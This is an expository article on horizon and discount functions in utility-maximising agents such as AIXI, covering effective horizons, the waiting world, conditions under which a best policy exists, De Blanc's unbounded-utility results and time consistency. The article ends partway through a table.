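# Discounting horizons in agents that maximise expected utility

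## How a horizon function enters an agent's valuation

Discounting means giving a good less weight the later it arrives. Economists discount when they compare streams of income or consumption, and computer scientists do so when they define what a learning agent should maximise. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) traces the usual method to Samuelson's 1937 discounted utility model, in which a plan's value is a weighted sum of its rewards, with earlier rewards usually weighing more. The weights hardly matter for an agent that will stop tomorrow, but over an open-ended future they determine whether the sum is finite and how much the agent will give up now for later gains.

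A horizon function takes the current time t and a step k at or after t, and returns w(t,k), the weight that the agent at time t gives to utility it will receive at step k. (Lattimore and Hutter swap the two letters.) If the weights fall as k grows, the horizon function is also a discount function. Some horizon functions do not have this shape, and at least one in the literature gives the present no weight. The "time horizon" that evaluators use to report how long a task an AI system can complete is a different quantity.

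### Actions, histories and beliefs

At each step, the agent picks an action from a finite set and the environment returns an observation. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, and whose observations are camera images and other sensor readings. In reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a numerical reward, which might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

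The history is the complete record of actions and observations so far. Much of the practical literature assumes that the latest observation can replace the whole history, which makes the environment a Markov decision process. The general theory does not make this assumption, so the agent may need any part of the history to decide well.

A policy is a contingent plan that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur. With two actions and two observations, a policy covers 4^10, or about a million, different ten-step histories.

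An environment is the counterpart of a policy. It takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for the next observation. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that these probabilities can mean either that the world behaves randomly or that it follows a fixed course the agent does not know. The mathematics is the same in both cases and also covers mixtures of the two.

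Since the agent does not know which environment it faces, it needs a prior, a degree of belief in each candidate environment before any evidence comes in. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) take the candidates to be computer programs. Their prior ρ gives every program a starting weight, and the agent rules out a program once it predicts an observation different from the one the agent received. Suppose two programs remain, 3 and 5 bits long, each with a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so if they disagree about the next observation, the agent assigns probability 0.8 to the shorter program's prediction and 0.2 to the longer one's.

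AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised, applies that prior to all programs. It is the best-known universal agent, meaning one that maximises expected utility under a prior over all computable environments. AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine can run it exactly, but researchers use it to study what a very capable goal-driven agent would do. The framework has changed little since Hutter devised it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) still defines AIXI as the best policy in a mixture of countably many environments, each weighted by its prior.

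This set-up assumes that the agent is outside its environment and affects it only through actions. Leike considers this accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but often untrue of agents in the real world, which are physically part of their surroundings.

### The value recursion

Ring and Orseau describe an agent by its utility function u, its horizon function w, its prior ρ, and its available actions and observations. The utility function assigns a number, normally between 0 and 1, to any history. For a reward-seeking agent that number is the latest reward, but u can depend on other features of the history instead.

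Write h for a history, k for its length, ha for the same history followed by action a, and hao for that history followed by observation o. Two equations then define value as seen from time t:

V(t, h) = w(t, k) · u(h) + max over a of V(t, ha)

V(t, ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · V(t, hao)

The first equation defines the value of a history as the utility it has just brought, multiplied by the weight for that step, plus the value of the best next action. The second equation defines the value of an action as a sum over the observations that might follow. Each term is ρ(o | ha), the agent's probability for that observation given everything so far, multiplied by the value of the longer history that would result. The first equation gives that value, with k increased by one, and so on into the future. At time t, the agent has a history h of t − 1 steps and takes the action a with the highest V(t,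 ha).

The recursion makes the value of a policy a weighted sum: the utility the agent expects at step t times w(t,t), plus the utility it expects at step t+1 times w(t,t+1), and so on until no nonzero weights remain. If infinitely many weights are nonzero, this sum must be finite to make sense without further conditions on the environment.

The value of t stays fixed throughout the recursion. When the agent at step 1 works out what it would do at step 5, it uses the weights w(1,k). When it reaches step 5, it recalculates with w(5,k), and nothing so far guarantees that the two calculations agree.

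Only the proportions among the weights affect behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter observe that multiplying all the weights that apply at a given t by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. Authors often rescale the weights in this way by dividing by their total, which keeps every value between 0 and 1 and makes values at different times comparable.

### A catalogue of horizon functions

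Most of the theory concerns six horizon functions. The table gives each formula for k ≥ t, then the weights an agent at step 1 would give to a few steps. The parameters are L = 10 for the fixed lifetime, m = 2 for the moving window, γ = 0.9, c = 1, and m = 3 for the single distant step.

| Horizon function | w(t,k) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if k ≤ L, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
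| Moving window | 1 if k − t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric | γ^(k−t), with γ between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.349 |
| Power (quadratic case) | 1/(k(k+1)) | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + c(k−t)) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.091 |
| One distant step | 1 if k − t = m, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent with a fixed lifetime counts every step equally up to a set date L and ignores everything after it. This is the obvious choice when the designers know the agent's end date. Hutter objects that they usually do not, because how long people let a system run tends to depend on how well it performs.

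A moving window also weighs its steps equally, but it always covers the present step and the next m steps. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead use this kind of window.

Geometric discounting multiplies the weight by the same factor γ for every step of delay. It is the most common choice, partly because the algebra is convenient. Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and then flatten out. With c = 1, the first step of delay halves the weight, while the step from a delay of 9 to a delay of 10 removes only about 9% of what is left. Economists have used this shape to model human choices. The weights shrink so slowly that their total is infinite, so Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1 when a finite total is needed.

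In power discounting, the weight depends on the calendar date k. The general form is k raised to a power below minus one. The quadratic case 1/(k(k+1)) is the most convenient because it equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the weights from step t onwards sum to exactly 1/t.

Ring and Orseau's four agents each combine a horizon function with a utility function. The reward-seeking agent uses the reward as its utility and a moving window as its horizon function, although Ring and Orseau add that their discussion holds for more general computable horizon functions. The prediction-seeking agent uses the same window, but its utility is 1 when it correctly predicts its next input and 0 otherwise, so it tries to make as many correct predictions as it can over the next m steps.

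The goal-seeking agent's utility is 1 at the one step where it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step. If all steps in the window had equal weight, the agent would have no reason to hurry within it. Ring and Orseau use the weights w(t,k) = 2^(t−k) so that the agent favours shorter routes. This is geometric discounting with γ = 1/2. Guaranteed success is worth half as much if it comes one step later, so the agent would prefer a 60% chance of success now to guaranteed success one step later.

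The fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, puts all its weight on the step m ahead. Its utility is −ρ(h), the negative of the prior probability of its history, so unlike the other utilities it is never positive. A history with low prior probability rules out many candidate programs, so the agent tries to have eliminated as many as possible by that step. What it knows at earlier steps has no value in itself. All four agents share one decision rule, but they behave very differently once the environment lets them tamper with their own inputs.

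### Delay or date

Three of these functions (the moving window, hyperbolic weights and the single distant step) depend only on the delay k − t. Lattimore and Hutter call such weights "sliding". An agent that uses them gives a utility ten steps away the same weight at step 1 as at step 1,000.

Fixed-lifetime and power weights depend on the date of the step being weighted, so the weight on step 50 is the same whether the agent considers it from step 1 or from step 49. As time passes, however, that weight changes relative to the weights still ahead. Under quadratic weights, the next step counts t/(t+2) times as much as the present one, which is a third at step 1 and about 98% at step 100, so the agent becomes more patient with age. An agent with a fixed lifetime instead looks less far ahead as it ages, because fewer steps remain before the end date.

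Geometric weights belong to both families because they can be written as γ^(k−t) or as γ^k. At any given t, the two versions differ only by the constant factor γ^t, which does not affect choices. This equivalence matters for whether an agent sticks to its plans.

A horizon function can also depend on t and k in ways that fit neither description. Hutter considers a window whose length is a multiple of the agent's age, so that an agent at step 100 looks ten times as far ahead as it did at step 10. Lattimore and Hutter allow an entirely new set of weights at every step. One motive they give is that humans become less short-sighted with age.

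### The effective horizon

Geometric and power weights never reach zero, so an agent that uses them has no last step that counts, but most of the weight still falls within a limited stretch of the future. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) defines the effective horizon at time t as the smallest number of steps h such that the weight from step t + h onwards is at most half of the weight from step t onwards. An agent is myopic if its effective horizon is short and patient if it is long, and both are matters of degree.

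For geometric weights the calculation is brief. The total from the present onwards is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). After h steps the remainder is γ^h/(1−γ), a share γ^h of the total. Setting γ^h = 1/2 and solving gives

h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ)

This effective horizon is about 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9, 13.5 at γ = 0.95 and 69 at γ = 0.99. (Steps are whole, so strictly the first two round up to 7 and 14.) It does not depend on t. Hutter remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, and that any effective horizon will be too short for some task. For example, five steps are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. He also uses a second measure, the total future weight divided by the weight on the present step. For geometric weights this is 1/(1−γ), or 10, 20 and 100 steps for the same values of γ, so it matters which measure an author uses.

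Under quadratic weights, the total from step t is 1/t and the remainder after h steps is 1/(t+h). The remainder is half the total when h = t, so the effective horizon is t steps. An agent at step 10 has half its weight in the next 10 steps, and an agent at step 1,000 has half its weight in the next 1,000. Hutter finds some appeal in this, since people seldom plan for more years than they have already lived. With a fixed lifetime, the effective horizon is half of the remaining steps. Hyperbolic weights have no effective horizon because their total is infinite.

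The share of one half is a convention. Leike, and Kim and Lee, define the effective horizon more generally as the number of steps until at most a chosen fraction of the weight remains. Choosing a small fraction limits the error from ignoring later steps. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and values are divided by the total weight, ignoring everything beyond the point where 1% of the weight remains changes a value by at most 0.01. That point comes after 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 459 at γ = 0.99. Kim and Lee rely on this kind of limit for their agent AIQI, which learns to predict its own discounted returns over a set number of steps instead of modelling the environment.

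The choice of share can also reverse a comparison between agents, or change it greatly. At step 7, quadratic weights and geometric weights with γ = 0.9 both have an effective horizon of 7 in whole steps, so the two agents are equally patient by the usual measure. But the quadratic agent takes 693 steps to reach its last 1% of weight, while the geometric agent takes 44.

### The waiting world

A small example allows a direct comparison of horizon functions. In the waiting world, the agent has two actions at each step, wait and collect. Waiting gives no reward. Collecting at step k gives a reward of k/(k+1), and no rewards follow. The reward for collecting is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. The example is from Lattimore and Hutter. Hutter had used a similar one in the 2006 paper, with a reward of (k−1)/k at step k.

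The waiting world has no uncertainty, so at step 1 the agent only has to choose the step at which to collect. The value of a plan to collect at step k is w(1,k) times k/(k+1). The table gives these values for two geometric agents and for an agent with a lifetime of ten steps.

| Collect at step | Payment | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value with a ten-step lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
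| 1 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6667 | 0.3333 | 0.6 | 0.6667 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | **0.6075** | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5832 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.9091 | 0.0018 | 0.3522 | **0.9091** |
| 11 | 0.9167 | 0.0009 | 0.3196 | 0 |

The agent with γ = 0.5 collects at once. With γ = 0.9, the best plan is to wait twice and collect at step 3, for a value of 0.6075, though collecting at step 2 would be almost as good. The agent with a ten-step lifetime plans to collect at step 10, as we can see by applying the recursion backwards from the last step. At step 10, collecting yields 10/11 and waiting yields nothing that the agent counts, so it would collect. At step 9, it would compare 9/10 now with 10/11 a step later, at equal weight, and wait. For the same reason, it would wait at every earlier step.

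Waiting from step k to step k+1 multiplies the payment by (k+1)²/(k(k+2)), which is 4/3 at the first step, 9/8 at the second and 16/15 at the third. A geometric agent gains by waiting as long as this factor times γ exceeds 1, so an agent with γ below 3/4 never waits. At γ = 0.95 the best step is the fourth, and at γ = 0.99 steps 9 and 10 tie. These dates fall well short of the effective horizons of 13.5 and 69 steps because the extra payment from waiting shrinks much faster than the weights do. With equal weights forever, waiting another step would always increase the payment slightly, so no date would be best.

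With quadratic weights, collecting at step k has value 1/(k+1)². This is highest at k = 1, so the agent collects at step 1. A hyperbolic agent with c = 1 does the same, but with c = 0.1 it plans to collect at step 3, for a value of 0.625. An agent that weighs only the step three ahead plans to collect at step 4. At step 1, an agent with a moving window over the present step and the next nine is indistinguishable from one with a ten-step lifetime, and both plan to collect at step 10 for a value of 10/11. They differ from step 2, when the window extends to step 11 but the lifetime still ends at step 10.

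## When an infinite future has a value and a best plan

An agent with an endless future can lack a best plan because its plans have infinite values, which it cannot rank, or because their finite values keep rising from one plan to the next without reaching a maximum. Discount weights with a finite sum rule out both problems as long as utility is bounded. Without such weights, the agent can be sure of a best plan only if the environment limits how much utility the agent can get in the far future.

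### Finite values

Suppose the size of the utility at any step is at most B. The term for step k is then at most B · w(t,k), so the value of a policy in any environment is at most B times the total weight. For example, with γ = 0.9 and utilities between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 10.

The bound also holds for an agent that does not know its environment. Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that, for agents with a finite lifespan, a policy's value under a prior is the average of its values in the candidate environments, weighted by their prior probabilities. The same holds over an infinite future if utility is bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. If each value is at most 10, their average is also at most 10.

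In an environment that gives utility 1 at every step, every policy's value equals the sum of the weights, so it is infinite if that sum is infinite. Values are therefore finite in all environments with bounded utility exactly when the weights have a finite sum.

Fixed lifetimes, moving windows and the single distant step have a finite total because only finitely many of their weights are nonzero. The others need a proof that the total is finite or infinite, because running totals can be misleading. The table gives the running totals from step 1 (from step 2 for the third row, because ln 1 = 0).

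| Weight on step k | First 1,000 steps | First million steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 0.9^(k−1) | 10.000 | 10.000 | 10 |
| 1/k² | 1.644 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 1/(k ln² k) | 1.965 | 2.037 | 2.110 |
| Hyperbolic with exponent 1.1, 1/k^1.1 | 5.573 | 8.073 | 10.584 |
| 1/k | 7.485 | 14.393 | infinite |
| Hyperbolic with c = 0.1 | 46.7 | 115.6 | infinite |
| Constant, 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | infinite |

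For decreasing weights, the sum of everything after step n is at most the area under the curve from n onwards. This area is 1/n for 1/k² and 1/ln n for 1/(k ln² k), so both totals are finite. The logarithm grows so slowly that more than 3% of the weight in the third row remains after a million steps, and the last 1% begins only around step 4 × 10^20. Hutter's 2006 paper includes these weights as a case where the effective horizon grows faster than the agent's age. The horizon at step k is about k² steps, so an agent at step 100 has half its remaining weight spread over roughly the next 10,000 steps. If the logarithm is not squared, the total is infinite.

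The weights 1/k have an infinite total. Steps 3 and 4 together add at least 2/4, steps 5 to 8 add at least 4/8, and steps 9 to 16 add at least 8/16. Each doubling of the date adds at least another half, so the total grows without limit. Hyperbolic weights with c = 1 are the same series counted from the present. Other values of c change the weights by at most a constant factor after the first step, so those totals are infinite too.

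Lattimore and Hutter suggest repairing hyperbolic discounting by raising the denominator to a power β slightly above 1. This changes the weights little over short delays. With c = 1, the weight on a utility ten steps away is 0.091 under the original formula, 0.089 with β = 1.01 and 0.072 with β = 1.1. But the effective horizon is about 580 steps with β = 1.1 and about 7 × 10^29 steps with β = 1.01. Someone who fitted these curves to choices over a few steps could hardly tell the exponents apart, though they imply very different long-run plans.

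### Comparing infinite totals

With equal weights, a payment of 1 at every step and a payment of 1 at every hundredth step both add up to infinity, so an agent that picks the policy with the highest value would treat them as a tie. Hyperbolic weights lead to the same tie, because 1/100 + 1/200 + 1/300 + … is one hundredth of an infinite sum, which is still infinite. The probability of an infinite total also stops affecting its expected value, as long as it is above zero. A one-in-a-million chance of an infinite total has the same expected value as a certainty.

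These ties can lead the agent to put off a reward forever. Suppose that pressing a button starts a payment of 1 at every step forever. Pressing it now and pressing it at the next step both have infinite value, so the agent never has a reason to press rather than wait. If it always waits, it earns nothing.

If utility can be negative, a total may not exist. When utility alternates between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0, so it does not converge. Averages and other undiscounted criteria can rank some of these streams of utility, but they have their own problems.

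### The lazy immortal agent

There may be no best plan even when every plan has a finite value. In the waiting world without discounting, every policy has a value below 1, but no collection date is best because the next one always yields more reward. Choosing the date at random does not help, because an average of numbers below 1 is still below 1.

The best plans for longer and longer lifetimes can converge to a bad plan for an endless future. Hutter sums this up by saying that immortal agents are lazy. In this world, the best plan for a fixed lifetime is to collect at the last step. As the lifetime grows, that step comes later, and the plans converge to never collecting, which is the worst policy.

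The agent could instead settle for a policy that is nearly as good as possible. Collecting at step 99 is worth 0.99, and no policy can beat that by more than 0.01. But in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) warn that with non-summable weights and no limit on the environment, even near-optimal policies may not exist. For example, suppose that collecting at step k pays 1 at each of the next k steps. No single reward exceeds 1 and every policy has a finite total, but those totals have no upper limit, so for any policy there is another that earns a million more.

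### The existence proof

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper proves that these failures cannot occur when the weights are summable, assuming that the sets of actions and observations are finite and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof treats policies as points in a space and shows that the space has no missing points and that value varies continuously across it.

The distance between two policies is e^(−T), where T is the earliest step at which they choose different actions after some history. Policies are therefore close if they agree for a long time, however much they differ afterwards. In the waiting world, the plans to collect at step 3 and at step 10 are about 0.05 apart, while the plans to collect at step 10 and never to collect are about 0.000045 apart.

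The set of policies is compact, meaning that any infinite list of policies contains an infinite sublist that converges to some policy. This holds because there are only finitely many ways to act over the first n steps. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 ways to act for one step, 32 for two and about 2.1 million for three, counting a choice for every possible history. Infinitely many policies on the list must therefore make the same choice at the first step, infinitely many of those must make the same choices at the second step, and so on. The limit is the policy that makes these shared choices at every step.

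The assumption of finitely many actions is needed here. If an agent could name any whole number n and receive 1 − 1/n, it would have no best answer even in a world that lasted one step.

**Continuity.** Two policies that agree before step n earn the same expected utility before step n. From then on, each earns at least 0 and at most

W(n) = w(1,n) + w(1,n+1) + w(1,n+2) + …

so their values differ by at most W(n). For γ = 0.9, this is about 0.057 if they agree for 49 steps and 0.0003 if they agree for 99. When the weights are summable, W(n) falls to zero as n grows, so policies that are close enough have values as close as one likes.

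**Maximum.** The values of all policies have a least upper bound, and some sequence of policies has values that approach it. Because the set of policies is compact, a subsequence converges to a policy. That policy's value equals the bound because value is continuous, so no policy is better. This step is the extreme value theorem.

In the undiscounted waiting world, the argument fails at continuity. The plans to collect at step 1, 2, 3 and so on have values that approach 1, but the plans themselves converge to never collecting, which has value 0. With γ = 0.9, the values of these plans eventually fall towards 0, which is the value of never collecting.

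In the theorem, "best" means best according to the weights that apply at step 1. Several plans may be best in this sense, and the proof doesn't show how to compute one. It also doesn't show whether the agent will still want to follow the plan later, when other weights may apply.

### The uniformity condition

W(n) bounds what any policy can earn from step n onwards. The continuity argument relies on this bound being the same for every policy. Lattimore and Hutter also wanted to cover weights that are not summable, so they needed a substitute for W(n).

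Write R(π,n) for the expected weighted utility that policy π has still to earn from step n onwards, as seen from the start. The 2011 condition, which the paper lists as Assumption 7, is that for every policy π,

R(π,n) → 0 as n → ∞

This condition is too weak to guarantee a best plan. When rewards are never negative, the remainder of a sum tends to zero exactly when the sum is finite, so the condition is equivalent to every policy having a finite value. The undiscounted waiting world described earlier meets this condition but has no best plan.

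The waiting world satisfies all the 2011 assumptions, including two actions and rewards between 0 and 1. For the plan to collect at step 50, the remainder is 50/51 up to step 50 and 0 from step 51. The same pattern holds for every other collection date, and if the agent never collects, the remainder is always 0. The theorem as worded in 2011 would therefore wrongly imply that the waiting world has a best policy.

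The mistake in the 2011 proof is in the continuity step. The proof bounds the difference in value between two policies that agree before step n by the sum of their remainders. It then lets n grow and applies the assumption to each policy separately. But the assumption covers only a fixed policy, and at least one of the two policies has to change as n grows if they are to agree for longer and longer. For example, never collecting and collecting at step n agree before step n, but the remainder of the second policy is n/(n+1), which approaches 1.

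In the later article, which appeared in a journal in 2014, Lattimore and Hutter replace the condition with a uniform one. The least upper bound of the remainders over all policies must now tend to zero:

sup over π of R(π,n) → 0 as n → ∞

This excludes the undiscounted waiting world, where the least upper bound is always 1 because some plans collect later than n, however large n is. The continuity proof now works as it does for summable weights, with the least upper bound in place of W(n), so the theorem holds.

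The article calls this restriction necessary to guarantee a best policy, but some environments that violate it have one anyway. For example, if collecting gave a reward of exactly 1 whenever the agent did it, and the agent did not discount, the least upper bound would again stay at 1, but any plan to collect would be best.

In other environments, weights with an infinite total meet the condition. A hyperbolic agent with c = 1 assigns a value of 1/(k+1) to collecting at step k, so in the waiting world no policy can earn more than 1/(n+1) from step n onwards. Such an agent can therefore have a best plan there, even though its weights would give infinite values in a world with a reward at every step.

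### Bounding the total reward

An agent can also do without discounting. Lattimore and Hutter attribute this proposal to Shane Legg and Hutter, who pointed out in 2007 that the environment can represent a preference for early or late rewards, as well as the risk that comes with delay. Every step then has weight 1, and the set of environments is restricted instead. In a simple version, an environment's rewards can never add up to more than 1, so every policy has a value between 0 and 1.

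Any geometric discount fits into this scheme. An environment that gives reward r at step k can be changed to give (1−γ) · γ^(k−1) · r instead. The undiscounted sum of the new rewards is then the old discounted value divided by the total discount weight.

The scheme also allows preferences that no horizon function can express. An environment could reward a report only if the agent finishes it by Friday, while the reward for planting a tree grows for decades. A horizon function would weight both kinds of reward equally at any given step. Lattimore and Hutter find the approach elegant but note that a discount function lets whoever controls the agent explicitly adjust its myopia. Without one, the controller would have to redesign the rewards.

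A bound on total reward makes values finite but does not guarantee a best plan. In the undiscounted waiting world, total reward never exceeds 1, yet there is no best plan. Adding mild discounting is enough to solve this. If total reward is at most 1 and the weights never rise, the discounted rewards from step n onwards add up to at most w(1,n) under any policy. The uniform condition therefore holds whenever such weights fall to zero, as 1/k and the original hyperbolic weights do.

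Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend the existence result to utility functions that are not sums over steps. Their utility function assigns a number to a whole infinite history and must be continuous, which means that the highest and lowest utilities still possible converge to the same number as more of the history becomes known. For a sum with summable weights and per-step utilities between 0 and 1, the gap between the highest and lowest after n steps is at most W(n+1), so the condition holds.

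Wyeth and Hutter use an undiscounted waiting world as their example of what goes wrong without continuity. However many times the agent has waited, its utility could still end up as low as 0 or close to 1, so the gap between the lowest and highest possible utilities never closes. Continuity also rules out infinite values when there are finitely many actions and observations, because the space of histories is then compact and a continuous function on a compact space is bounded.

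### Unbounded utility under a universal prior

Infinite values can also arise from summing over hypotheses about the world, even when every environment the agent considers gives it a finite utility. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, studied an agent that gives positive probability to every computable environment consistent with its data. He concluded that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the problem to agents that act and observe repeatedly.

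The 2009 theorem assumes that the prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can compute a positive lower bound on this probability from the environment's description. Utility depends on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions. A program must be able to compute a lower bound on utility from a finite beginning of that sequence, and there must be no upper limit on these bounds. For example, if utility were the total number of paperclips the agent ever sees, the number seen so far would be such a bound.

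Under these assumptions, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

The proof finds environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. If the nth environment had probability 2^(−n) and utility 3^n, for example, its contribution to the expected utility would be 1.5^n, and the sum would be infinite. De Blanc shows that the agent's prior always contains a sequence that is at least as bad:

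1. For any number m, a search program can find a string of perceptions that guarantees a utility of at least m.
2. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n computer programs outputs, ignoring those that never finish. B(n) exceeds any given computable function f infinitely often, because a program can be written to obtain its own position n in the list and output a number above f(n).
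3. For each program on the list, there is an environment that runs the program, takes its output m, and shows the agent the string that guarantees a utility of m. It does this whatever the agent does.
4. A mechanical recipe turns each program into the description of its environment. The probability of the environment therefore has a computable lower limit, and B(n) exceeds the reciprocal of that limit infinitely often. Each time, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1.
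5. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot converge.

These environments ignore the agent's actions, so they contribute the same infinite amount to every policy and the agent cannot compare its options. More experience does not help, because after any history, some environments of this kind reproduce that history first and only then show the high-utility string. They assign probability 1 to everything observed so far, so updating on the evidence never lowers their probability.

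De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest solution. AIXI with bounded rewards and summable weights already has such a function. The agent could also exclude some computable environments from its prior, but it would then no longer be universal.

Another way to avoid De Blanc's theorem is to use a utility function that depends on something other than perceptions, such as the world itself, though he thinks a similar argument might work for some of these functions. He considers the focus on perceptions perhaps his most philosophically questionable assumption, and compares it to supposing that people care about their perception of their family instead of the family itself.

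Expected utility can also be finite when utility is unbounded and uncomputable. In de Blanc's example, utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions, the length of the shortest program that generates them. His illustrative prior gives the ith program a weight proportional to 2^(−i), while the complexity of what it generates grows only about as fast as the logarithm of i, so the expected utility is finite.

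### When time weights help

De Blanc's theorem can be used to work out when time weights would help, though he does not discuss them. If each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, the undiscounted total is unbounded only because the future is endless. Geometric weights with γ = 0.9 limit the total to 10 in every environment, so the theorem no longer applies and expected utility is finite under any prior.

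If a single step can bring arbitrarily large utility, no choice of positive weights can solve the problem, because multiplying an unbounded utility by a fixed positive weight leaves it unbounded. De Blanc allows perceptions to be any natural numbers, so an environment could present the agent with an arbitrarily large number at step 1. Even an agent that cares only about the present step would have to consider the full range of hypotheses about that step.

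Between these extremes, each step k may have its own ceiling M(k) that rises with k. Such a ceiling always exists when there are finitely many actions and observations, because there are then only finitely many histories of each length. Values are finite if the sum of w(t,k) · M(k) over all future steps is finite.

Suppose an agent makes at most one object per step and its utility at each step is the number it has made so far, so the ceiling on its utility at step k is M(k) = k. With γ = 0.9, the sum from step 1 is 1 + 2 · 0.9 + 3 · 0.81 + …, which equals 100. With quadratic weights, the term for step k is k/(k(k+1)) = 1/(k+1), and the sum is infinite. An agent with quadratic weights would have finite values for bounded rewards but could have an infinite value for a steadily growing stockpile. If the ceiling doubles at each step, the sum is infinite even with γ = 0.9, since each term is 1.8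 times the one before. The sum is then finite only if γ is below 1/2.

For any given ceiling M(k) on the utility at step k, some weights fall steeply enough to keep the total finite. For example, the weights 2^(−k)/M(k) keep it at or below 1. They also limit the remainder from step n onwards for all policies at once, so a best plan exists. But in practice such weights could make the agent extremely myopic. If the highest conceivable utility at step 20 is a trillion, a utility of 1 at that step would count for about 10^(−18).

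## Which horizons let an agent keep its plans

When an agent recalculates its best plan with the weights for a later step, it may prefer a different plan. A horizon function is time-consistent if this never happens in any environment. The actions that looked best for any history from an earlier step must still look best when the agent reaches that history.

### Strotz's consumer

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock over a period of time and may revise the plan at any moment. He distinguished weighting future consumption by its delay from weighting it by its date. The consumer might care about drinking champagne next 26 September because that date is a certain time away, or because it is his birthday.

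Under the best plan, the weight on a date times the marginal utility of consumption at that date is the same for all dates. Otherwise, the consumer could gain by moving a little consumption from one date to another. How the consumer divides consumption between two future dates therefore depends on the ratio of their weights, and the consumer keeps the plan only if this ratio stays the same as the dates come closer.

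Suppose the utility of consuming x is ln x. Marginal utility is then 1/x, so the best plan makes consumption proportional to the discount weights. A hyperbolic consumer with c = 1 has 33 units for three steps. The weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the consumer plans to consume 18, 9 and 6. At step 2, 15 units remain, but the weights on the last two steps are now 1 and 1/2, so the consumer takes 10 and leaves 5 instead of the planned 9 and 6. A geometric consumer with γ = 1/2 and 35 units plans to consume 20, 10 and 5. At step 2 this consumer also has 15 units left, and divides them into 10 and 5 as planned.

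Strotz proved that when weights depend only on delay, the consumer confirms the original plan at every later date only if the weights are geometric. He called this the harmony case. The proof also holds beyond the simple consumption problem, when the constraints are complicated or utility depends in complicated ways on past and planned consumption, as long as the passage of time affects the problem only by shifting the weights.

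### The general test

Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents that may use an entirely new set of weights at every step. Their theorem states that a horizon function is time-consistent exactly when, for every t, there is a number a(t) such that

w(t,k) = a(t) · w(1,k) for all k ≥ t

The number a(t) can change with the current time t but must be the same for all future steps k. It must also be positive, since the agent always gives weight to at least one present or future step.

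One direction of the proof is immediate, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies.

For the other direction, take two steps i and j, both at or after t. Consider an environment where the agent's only decision comes at step t, when it chooses between a reward r at step i and a reward s at step j. By the step-1 weights, the reward at step i is better if s/r is below w(1,i)/w(1,j). By the step-t weights, it is better if s/r is below w(t,i)/w(t,j). If these two ratios differ, there are rewards for which s/r lies between them, and the agent will rank those rewards one way at step 1 and the opposite way at step t. A time-consistent agent never does this, so the ratios must be equal. This holds for every pair of steps, so all the weights from step t onwards must have changed by the same factor. (Lattimore and Hutter use rewards that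 tie exactly at step 1 and show that they must still tie at step t, which leads to the same conclusion.)

If an agent gives a future step zero weight at step 1, it must also give that step zero weight later to keep its plans. Otherwise it would at first give up any reward at that step for the smallest reward at a step with positive weight, and later refuse the same trade.

With hyperbolic weights and c = 1, an agent can reverse its own plan. At step 1, it weights step 2 1.5 times as much as step 3, but at step 2 it weights step 2 twice as much. Suppose it can have a reward of 0.5 at step 2 or 0.9 at step 3. At step 1 these are worth 0.25 and 0.3, so it plans to wait. At step 2 they are worth 0.5 and 0.45, so it takes the smaller reward. People often reverse their choices in a similar way.

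Strotz's result follows from applying the theorem to weights that depend only on delay, w(t,k) = f(k−t). Comparing step 2 with step 1 gives f(k−2) = a(2) · f(k−1) for every k ≥ 2, so f(0) = a(2) · f(1), f(1) = a(2) · f(2), and so on. Each weight is therefore the previous one divided by a(2), which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/a(2), or no discounting if a(2) = 1.

### Testing the catalogue

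The table compares the weights on steps 3 and 4 as seen from step 1 and from step 3, using the same parameters as the earlier catalogue.

| Horizon function | Weights seen from step 1 | Weights seen from step 3 | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, L = 10 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| Moving window, m = 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | No |
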